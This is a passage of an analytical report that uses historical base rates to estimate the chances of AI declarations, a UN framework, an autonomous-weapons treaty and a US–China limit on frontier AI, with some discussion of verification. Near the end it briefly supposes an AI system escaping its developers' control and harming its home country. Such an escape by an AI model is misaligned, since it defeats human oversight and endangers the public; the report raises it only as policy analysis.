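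The same formula can turn a forecast with several deadlines into yearly rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey on when the United States, Britain or the European Union would first restrict the public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 percent chance by 2028, 50 percent by 2030 and 75 percent by 2034. If each deadline means the end of the year, these forecasts imply a chance of about 11 percent a year through 2028, 18 percent a year in 2029 and 2030, and 16 percent a year from 2031 through 2034.

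The wording of such questions matters a great deal. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

### How the reference class changes the estimate

The table below applies Laplace's rule to several sets of cases from the earlier sections.

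| Past cases | What counts as success | Count | Smoothed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal arms control talks involving the United States | Any agreement | 35 of 43 | 80% |
| Proposals in all four fields | Adopted with the main limit intact | 28 of 47 | 59% |
| Arms control proposals | Adopted with the main limit intact | 7 of 15 | 47% |
| Formal talks on the sea and space | Any agreement | 3 of 8 | 40% |
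| Widely used technologies whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart | Any agreement | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| Proposals in all four fields | Binding, in force, main limit intact, with the countries that matter most | 5 of 47 | 12% |
| Calls to halt biotechnology research | Binding worldwide rule | 0 of 10 | 8% |

The 59 and 12 percent figures cover the same 47 proposals, so the difference between them comes entirely from a stricter definition of success. The 5 is the midpoint of the range four to six. The fall from 59 to 47 percent comes from looking only at arms control. A forecaster can usually settle the definition of success by reading the question carefully, but has to use judgement to choose the cases.

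### Technologies held back without a treaty

All these counts start from attempts to reach an agreement. An alternative reference class is technologies that people could have pursued but held back from, with or without a treaty. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has been collecting examples and described a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still needed further analysis.

Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives examples of technology projects that were dropped. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. Nuclear-powered aircraft were abandoned because of their risks and costs, and states gave up most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered.

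The same history can count as a failure or a success depending on the reference class. The proposed treaty on radiological weapons is coded *abandoned*, so it is a failure if we count only treaties, even though the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up developing the weapons.

Maas's list isn't enough to calculate a success rate, because it leaves out the technologies that people went on to develop. Its 160 cases of restraint would mean a rate of 80 percent if there were 200 tempting technologies in total, but 1.6 percent if there were 10,000. Nuclear weapons programmes are an exception, because their approximate number is known. Ten countries, including South Africa, have built nuclear weapons, so about 70 percent of the programmes ended without producing one. Some of those programmes were only ideas, though, and treaties and alliances contributed to many of the decisions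 to stop.

The main objection to this class is that many of the technologies were too expensive or did not work well. Nobody could make a nuclear-powered aircraft practical, so its abandonment is weak evidence that people would give up a useful technology. Maas accepts that this explains some cases, but thinks people looking back are too quick to assume a technology was never viable. Political infighting or diplomatic bargaining stopped others, and real concern about risks, treaty commitments or public opinion seems to have stopped a few. Maas also thinks the list may be too short, since an abandoned idea often leaves little trace.

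The reply shows that restraint sometimes has other causes, but not how often. Maas attributes only "a few cases" to concern about risks or norms, so most of the list may be a poor guide to a technology that works and makes money. It can also be hard to tell whether a treaty caused the restraint. Maas credits treaties with ending the weather control programmes of the Vietnam War era, but the United States stopped seeding clouds over Vietnam in 1972, five years before the treaty on environmental warfare.

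The research group AI Impacts tried to avoid this objection by looking for technologies that someone had a large incentive to pursue. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that AI Impacts researcher Jeffrey Heninger investigated.

| Technology | Estimated value given up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
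| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards were reluctant to approve them |

According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, social norms discouraged people from going ahead in each case, especially when regulators could enforce them. Regulators also had reason to be cautious, since they would be blamed if an approved project went badly but get little credit if it went well. Limits on use then slowed development. With fewer nuclear plants built, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply, so nuclear power remained uncompetitive in many places.

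These norms can weaken quickly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years.

AI Impacts' biggest doubt is whether any one actor was giving up all this money. Vaccine trials with deliberate infection might have saved many lives by speeding up approval, but Pfizer would not necessarily have earned much more. The incentive in these cases may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The three cases also cannot give a rate of restraint, because researchers chose them as examples of someone holding back. Laplace's rule would turn three out of three into 80 percent, but that figure would be meaningless for a sample selected this way.

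Both sources give reasons to think AI will be harder to hold back. Maas notes that restraint was easier in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and had no profitable uses along the way, or when one institution controlled it. AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of AI's value than they could with nuclear power or geoengineering. It also notes that a data centre training an AI system may be hard to distinguish from one updating a search engine, whereas a nuclear plant under construction is easy to spot.

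### Do base rates apply to a new technology?

Research on forecasting generally favours starting from base rates. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman illustrated why with a team he joined in Israel in the 1970s to write a school curriculum. The members expected to finish in about two years, but they took eight. One of them had known that about 40 percent of similar teams never finished and that the rest took seven to ten years.

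Harford (2026) reports in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected predictions from 284 experts over about two decades. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better than the experts. In later forecasting tournaments, about an hour of training made people roughly 6 to 11 percent more accurate. The training encouraged them to look for comparable past cases, but it also included other advice, so base rates may explain only part of the improvement.

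The opposing view is that an unprecedented technology has no fair reference class. AI resembles nuclear technology in its military importance, software in how easily people can copy it, and electricity in its range of uses. Each comparison suggests a different rate, so a forecaster can pick the one that gives the answer they want.

Recent experience offers this view some support. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

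Todd's comparison concerns how fast the technology improves, not how governments negotiate. US ratification of an AI treaty would still need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, and the Conference on Disarmament would still work by consensus. Base rates should therefore be more reliable for predicting ratification than for predicting whether talks begin, because the start of talks depends more on how governments see the technology. Rapid progress could frighten governments into negotiating, but could also leave too little time for the years of preparation that most treaties have needed.

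A forecaster can combine both kinds of evidence by starting from a base rate and adjusting it for specific differences. Suppose the base rate is 12 percent, or odds of 12 to 88. If the new proposal has a feature that was twice as common among past successes as among past failures, the odds double to 24 to 88, which is 21 percent. If the feature was half as common among successes as among failures, the estimate falls to 6 percent. The forecaster still has to judge how strong each piece of evidence is, and should not double-count features that overlap, such as distrust between rivals and difficulty agreeing on inspections.

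AI systems may soon help with such estimates. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that they now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Researchers do not yet know how well this performance carries over to other kinds of questions, including the conditional questions needed to estimate the probability of a chain of steps.

### What forecasters expected in 2026

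The most relevant public forecasts come from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In June 2026, its forecasters gave a 9 percent chance that the United States and China would agree to limit the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems) before 2029. That is a little under 4 percent a year, slightly below the average rate for the arms control proposals.

Forecasters thought a new institution was more likely than a limit. The forecast in Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* was 35 percent in July 2026 for a body that includes at least three G7 countries. It had been 46 percent in September 2025, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 52.00% on 2025-09-11* (2025). Most of the drop could come from the shorter time remaining, which would have lowered the forecast to about 37 percent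 if the chance per year had stayed constant.

Older forecasts show how much the probability depends on the stage a treaty must reach and the wording of the question. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35 percent chance that the United States and China would both sign such a treaty by 2030, and 58 percent by 2035. That month, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave only 20 and 30 percent chances that both would be parties to one by those dates. Forecasters expected signature to lead to membership by the same date only a little over half the time, which is close to the 0.6 in the chain above. Both questions also count treaties that only monitor AI, which may help explain why their probabilities are so much higher than 9 percent. Metaculus' *Will an international AI regulatory agency,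 like IAEA* (2023) gave a 50 percent chance that month that an agency would be founded before 2030, although an agency with powers like the IAEA's would be harder to create than one that only has to focus on safety.

These crowds are small (69 to 144 people where the number is known), and their forecasts for 2029 and later cannot yet be checked.

Foreign policy experts were also pessimistic. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a Council on Foreign Relations survey from April to June 2026 with 362 responses. On a scale where 100 means that all major countries follow common, enforced rules on AI, the median prediction for 2035 was 29, which is a score and not a 29 percent chance of a treaty. Of those who gave their location, 84 percent were based in North America, so the survey provides little evidence of what experts in China expect.

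Survey respondents considered a US–China deal the most likely route to binding rules for more countries, but Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, call such a deal "a dim prospect". Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, also expected little agreement from a meeting between Trump and Xi planned for Washington that autumn. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the two countries might cooperate on its most dangerous risks. More than 70 percent of the survey's respondents thought a serious AI accident would make international rules more coherent.

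## What do the base rates imply for current AI proposals?

Governments will probably sign more declarations on AI in the next few years, but a binding, verified limit on the most advanced systems is unlikely before the end of 2030. The chances of a treaty on autonomous weapons fall in between, and depend mostly on whether its supporters are willing to go ahead without the United States and Russia.

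The probabilities below are this report's rough estimates, not published forecasts. Each is for one specific event, because "an AI treaty" could mean many different things.

| Proposal | Event | Closest past cases | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | The United States and China both join the same statement on AI safety by the end of 2028 | Political commitments | 50–75% |
| UN framework | The General Assembly adopts one by the end of November 2027 | UN texts on forests and cloning | 10–25% |
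| UN framework with independent oversight | The United States and China accept oversight of their own developers by the end of 2030 | Nuclear inspections, biological weapons protocol | 2–5% |
| Council of Europe convention | The United States becomes a party by the end of 2030 | Treaties signed but never ratified | 2–5% |
| Autonomous weapons, consensus talks | States adopt a binding protocol by the end of 2030 | Earlier protocols from the same talks | 5–15% |
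| Autonomous weapons, coalition | Willing states finish their own treaty by the end of 2030 | Landmines, cluster munitions, nuclear ban | 20–40% |
| Amodei's plan | Congress lets the US government block risky training by the end of 2028 | Genetic engineering bills of the 1970s | 5–15% |
| Limits among companies | At least three leading developers adopt a shared capability limit by the end of 2028 | Biologists' voluntary pauses | 10–25% |
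| US–China limit of any kind | The two governments agree on one by the end of 2030 | Arms control proposals | 5–20% |
| Binding, verified US–China limit | It is in force by the end of 2030 | CFCs, chemical weapons | 1–3% |
| Verified halt to larger training runs | It is in force by the end of 2030 | Baruch Plan | Under 1% |

### Declarations

The newest declaration is the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promised to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms for shutting down their models, even during training. They also agreed to support outside testing, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". All the signatories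 agreed to work on common evaluation methods and to share information about serious incidents.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and that its text sets no shared risk limits. Without a specific limit, it would not count as a proposal in any of the earlier tables. It is a political commitment, and compliance may be patchy, as it was with AI companies' voluntary commitments to the White House.

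The United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in November 2023, and a year later Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But in February 2025 the United States refused to sign a summit statement in Paris that China supported. If the chance of another statement that both countries join is 30 to 50 percent a year, the chance of at least one by the end of 2028 is 51 to 75 percent.

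The G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, offers one opportunity. Britain wants to raise international AI standards at the group's 2027 meeting, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). A text about testing methods would have a better chance there than one that mentions regulation.

### A UN framework

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a multilateral framework on AI risks within a year, with credible and independent oversight. He was speaking at the end of a summit in Barbados (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). He suggested countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)).

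Leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission had already made a similar request in September. They signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Germany, Canada, Singapore and South Africa were among the countries represented, but the United States and China were not.

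One year is very little time. The non-binding forest principles took almost two years from the first formal proposal, and the non-binding declaration on human cloning took three and a half. Even the Ottawa Treaty on landmines, which only willing states negotiated, took 14 months. Guterres's term is nearly over, so a successor will have to lead most of the work.

However, the General Assembly can adopt a text by majority vote, and the UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it to build on. Guterres wants governments to use both (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). A 10 to 25 percent chance of some kind of framework by his deadline therefore seems reasonable, and perhaps twice that with two more years.

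Independent oversight of American and Chinese developers is much less likely. The most encouraging precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, and it began work in 1957. Both superpowers joined, but they did not have to open their weapons programmes to its inspectors. Other countries joined partly because the agency promised to help them with civilian nuclear technology.

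AI diplomats could offer a similar bargain. Participants at the Barbados summit proposed giving countries access to a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. This could attract many states to a framework, but it offers nothing to the United States and China, which already have computing power. The estimate of 2 to 5 percent is low because both countries would have to accept the inspections that the two superpowers avoided in 1957.

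### The Council of Europe convention

The first binding international treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed it on the first day. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They have more freedom in how they deal with private companies, and need not apply the convention to national security.

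The convention does not limit how capable an AI system may be, so it is a poor precedent for proposals that do. It needs only five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe. Entry into force is therefore an easy test, and a better one is whether the states with leading developers join.

American membership is unlikely under President Trump, who told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026). A new president will take office in January 2029, two years before the forecast period ends. But the United States often signs treaties and then leaves them unratified for decades, as it has with the nuclear test ban. The estimate would rise if a later president were willing to join by executive agreement.

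### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose members banned blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, a majority wanted to open negotiations on a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

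The convention works by consensus, and Russia and the United States opposed the plan. Russia argued that the existing laws of war are sufficient, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the text shrank during the week:

- Early in the week, a majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
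- By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
- On Friday and into the night, supporters gave up the word "protocol" and settled for "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, a new version would have had states negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

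A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate (ICRC (2026)).

The convention's own record looks better than this outcome suggests. Since 1995 its members have tried to write new binding rules on five subjects. They succeeded with blinding lasers, landmines and unexploded munitions left after a war, although the landmine rules were weak. They failed with anti-vehicle mines in 2006 and cluster munitions in 2011. Three successes in five attempts give a smoothed rate of 57 percent.

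That rate is far too high for autonomous weapons. The last success was in 2003, and Russia and the United States already disagree with the majority about whether new law is needed. Armies are also using increasingly autonomous weapons in current wars, whereas no army had come to depend on blinding lasers. And a ban would be hard to verify, because a software update could turn a remotely controlled drone into an autonomous one.

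If the experts have a 40 to 60 percent chance of producing any text, and a text has a 10 to 25 percent chance of becoming a binding protocol, the overall chance of a binding protocol is 4 to 15 percent. If Russia changed its position, that estimate would rise only a little unless the United States changed its position too.

Supporters could instead leave the consensus talks, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions. Løvold thinks states serious about the problem will now have to do this. Each of the three coalitions described earlier finished a treaty in less than two years, but we know of them because they succeeded. It is also unclear which government would lead, as Canada and Norway did, and many governments may want to wait for the experts to finish in 2028.

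Suppose the chance that a separate negotiation starts in time is 30 to 50 percent, and the chance that it then produces a treaty by the end of 2030 is 60 to 80 percent. The chance of getting a treaty this way is then 18 to 40 percent. An early announcement by a committed sponsor would raise this estimate the most. The treaty would probably not include the United States or Russia, so it would have to work mainly by making these weapons less acceptable.

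### What would a limit on advanced AI involve?

The more ambitious proposals would restrict the development of AI itself. They differ in which parties would have to agree and how much those parties would have to give up.

The mildest current proposal is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026. In it, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter proposes no limit, so it is closer to the technical preparation that preceded the chemical weapons ban than to a draft treaty.

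On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI went further, proposing that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that the suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to work with OpenAI but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

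*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a conditional treaty. Any developer using more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of its models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, wants a halt now. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of the estimated amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and governments would track chips and restrict research that could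 make the limit ineffective. More than 60 organisations and experts have also called for a global moratorium on frontier AI (Business and Human Rights Centre, *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*).

A conditional treaty is easier to sign than a halt because nobody has to stop at first. But it postpones the hardest dispute until the institutes want to pause a leading company's model. The United States or China would then have to accept a decision that the other country's officials helped make. The argument over the veto in the Baruch Plan was about much the same problem.

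### Features that help and features that hurt

AI lacks several features that were common among successfully controlled technologies. The same model can help a company write software and help an army plan attacks, so outsiders can't easily tell civilian from military uses. AI is also spreading throughout the economy. States have rarely limited technologies with both of these traits, and have never agreed to inspections for one.

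States mostly gave up technologies they could do without, but the American and Chinese governments both see advanced AI as important to growth and military power. AI developers also have a lot of money at stake and no close substitute to sell in place of more capable models.

Rapid progress makes any fixed limit less effective over time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, if a treaty took four years to negotiate, developers would by then need only one sixty-fourth as much computing power to reach the same performance as when talks began. Negotiators would have to lower the limit regularly, perhaps by a vote like the one that speeds up cuts under the Montreal Protocol.

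Concentrated supply should make AI easier to control. A few companies design the most advanced AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of them, and ASML is the only supplier of the machines needed to print them. Only a small number of developers can afford to train the leading models. Governments found CFCs easier to control because few companies made them.

The developers' requests for limits are also unusual, and resemble DuPont's support for controls on CFCs. But DuPont expected to sell a replacement, while an AI company that asks for limits may mainly want to slow its competitors. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has called one such plan "regulatory capture". The motive matters less than whether a company still supports a limit once the limit costs it money.

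### Can anyone check a limit?

Large training runs need large data centres, which use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide from satellites. The difficulty is finding out what the chips inside are doing. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, examined ten methods in three groups:

- methods that need little or no cooperation, such as satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data and whistleblowers
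- inspections of data centres, chip factories and developers
- features built into chips that reveal their location or report how they are used.

A limit on the number of chips would be easiest to check, like the limit on missile silos in SALT I. But as training methods improve, the number of chips becomes a worse measure of a country's AI capabilities, so a treaty based on it might still need inspectors.

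The transparency-security trade-off applies here too, because inspectors could learn a company's training methods or help someone steal its models. A chip that reported only whether a training run exceeded the limit would reveal much less, as the X-ray scanner did at the Soviet missile factory. Engineers would have to build such a system, and each government would have to believe that the other could not tamper with it. A successful joint test would considerably raise the estimates for a verified limit.

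### What Washington and Beijing want

The American position shifted during the autumn but remains closer to voluntary measures than to a treaty. Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026) reports that in early November President Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. His condition makes a deal that binds China more attractive than rules that apply only to American companies. But two weeks later he rejected "robust regulation", which would include most of what a verified limit would require.

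China prefers working through international bodies and presents AI governance partly as a question of fair access. In July 2025 it published a global action plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly based in Shanghai. The plan supports safety testing and shared standards but does not cap AI capabilities. China could object to a limit that froze the American lead, as the Soviet Union objected to the missile freeze proposed in 1964.

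Both governments have some interest in talks, but neither has offered to give up anything important. They could more easily agree on emergency communication, incident reporting or keeping dangerous models away from terrorists.

### National law as a first step

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The legislation would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

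Amodei's plan is national, so the international success rates do not apply to it directly. In the 1970s, members of Congress proposed many controls on genetic engineering, but none passed, partly because scientists had adopted their own rules. Amodei's plan has a better start because several heads of AI companies support it, but given the administration's opposition, a reasonable estimate of its chance of becoming law by the end of 2028 is 5 to 15 percent. A weaker law that requires only reports or testing is more likely.

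National rules can make an international agreement easier to reach, as the American ban on most CFC sprays may have done for the Montreal Protocol. A US law on AI would give American developers a reason to want foreign competitors held to the same rules. It would also lead to trained evaluators and methods that a treaty could use.

Companies could act sooner by agreeing on a limit among themselves. Biologists kept to both of the voluntary pauses described earlier, but these were short and required little sacrifice. AI developers would lose revenue, would have to agree on how to measure capability, and could face lawsuits for agreeing with competitors to slow down. Chatbot subscribers have already filed such a suit, as the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). The estimate of 10 to 25 percent would rise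 if the government gave companies clear legal permission to cooperate on safety.

### The chance of a US–China limit

The estimate for a US–China agreement starts with the chance that formal talks on a specific limit open by the end of 2028. That chance is perhaps 20 to 40 percent, a range centred on the earlier guess for an ordinary proposal. Four in five formal arms control talks led to an agreement, but many lasted several years, so talks that began in 2028 might have only a 30 to 50 percent chance of producing one by the end of 2030.

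Multiplying the two gives a 6 to 20 percent chance of a limit of any kind, including a voluntary one. Extending the Metaculus forecast of a little under 4 percent a year to the end of 2030 gives about 15 percent.

Most of these agreements would probably be political commitments with few checks. If a tenth to a fifth of them were binding, verified and in force by the deadline, the chance of such a limit would be 0.6 to 4 percent.

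Another way to estimate a current AI proposal's chances is to start with the 12 percent of past proposals that passed the strictest test, which gives odds of 12 to 88. We can halve the odds because civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, halve them again because of AI's commercial value, and double them to account for concentrated supply and support from developers. The result is odds of 6 to 88, or a probability of about 6 percent.

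These adjustments are judgements, and the one for dual use may be too generous. In Vaynman and Volpe's data, military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart in 4 of the 22 cases with an agreement and in all 7 without one. Using these proportions directly would divide the odds by more than five instead of two and lower the final estimate to a little under 3 percent.

Neither figure has a deadline. The four clearest successes took between six and 25 years from the first formal proposal to entry into force, so much of the 3 to 6 percent chance falls after 2030. The estimate for a binding, verified limit by 2030 is still 1 to 3 percent because two countries can act faster than a hundred. MIRI's halt would be only one version of such a limit, and it would require the most from the two states whose consent it needs.

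### Is history a fair guide to AI?

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz argues that even an imperfect analogy can help researchers think about rivalry between states, avoid repeating approaches that failed, and discuss radical proposals more easily. Critics often reject the comparison because the technologies are so different. Hatz's points are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they do not show that AI treaties will succeed as often as nuclear ones.

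Vermeer's study for RAND, an American research institute, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. The best comparison depends on how harmful AI turns out to be and how many resources people need to build or use it. Nuclear controls are a useful guide as long as training the strongest models requires huge data centres, but encryption is a closer match if people can copy equally dangerous models and run them cheaply. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption for decades, then relaxed most of its rules between 1996 and 2000, after the software had spread.

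The success rate we should expect may therefore fall over time, as AI abilities that are expensive today become cheap. Even the Paris Call acknowledged the risk that people will remove safeguards from models anyone can download.

Wasil, Barnett and colleagues looked for lessons in five security arrangements, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, the START treaties and the Biological Weapons Convention. They concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, incentives to join, real enforcement and a way to adapt as the technology changes. Because they studied only arrangements that were adopted, their findings can help with designing a treaty but not with estimating how likely one is.

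*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejects the security comparison and likens AI to electricity and the internet. It argues that controls to prevent the spread of AI would be nearly impossible to enforce, and that governments should make society more resilient instead. If this is right, even 1 to 3 percent may be too high, because states have never agreed to cap the overall development of such a general technology.

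AI could also differ in a way that makes agreement easier. A nuclear weapon is mainly a danger to a country's enemies, but an AI system that escapes its developers' control could harm the country that built it. If leaders in Washington and Beijing came to believe this, each would have a reason to slow down regardless of what the other did. Similarly, cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did so. This belief would change the estimates more than any improvement in treaty design, and it would not require the two governments to trust each other.

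A serious accident is the most obvious event that could prompt international agreement on AI. After the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986, governments agreed within five months on two conventions, one on early notification of accidents and another on emergency assistance, but they did not agree to limit nuclear power. An AI accident might likewise lead quickly to binding rules on reporting incidents, with limits on development taking longer.

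A future shock could make a US–China limit more likely, but low base rates are less misleading than people who expect a shock often argue. If the chance of a limit is 6 percent without a major accident and 18 percent with one, and the chance of an accident is 30 percent, the overall chance is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 18, or 9.6 percent. However, the historical rates already include many proposals that followed shocks, from Hiroshima to the gene-edited children, so adding a large increase for a future shock would partly count the same effect twice. It makes more sense to raise the estimates after an accident, once it is clear whether the two governments blame the technology or each other.
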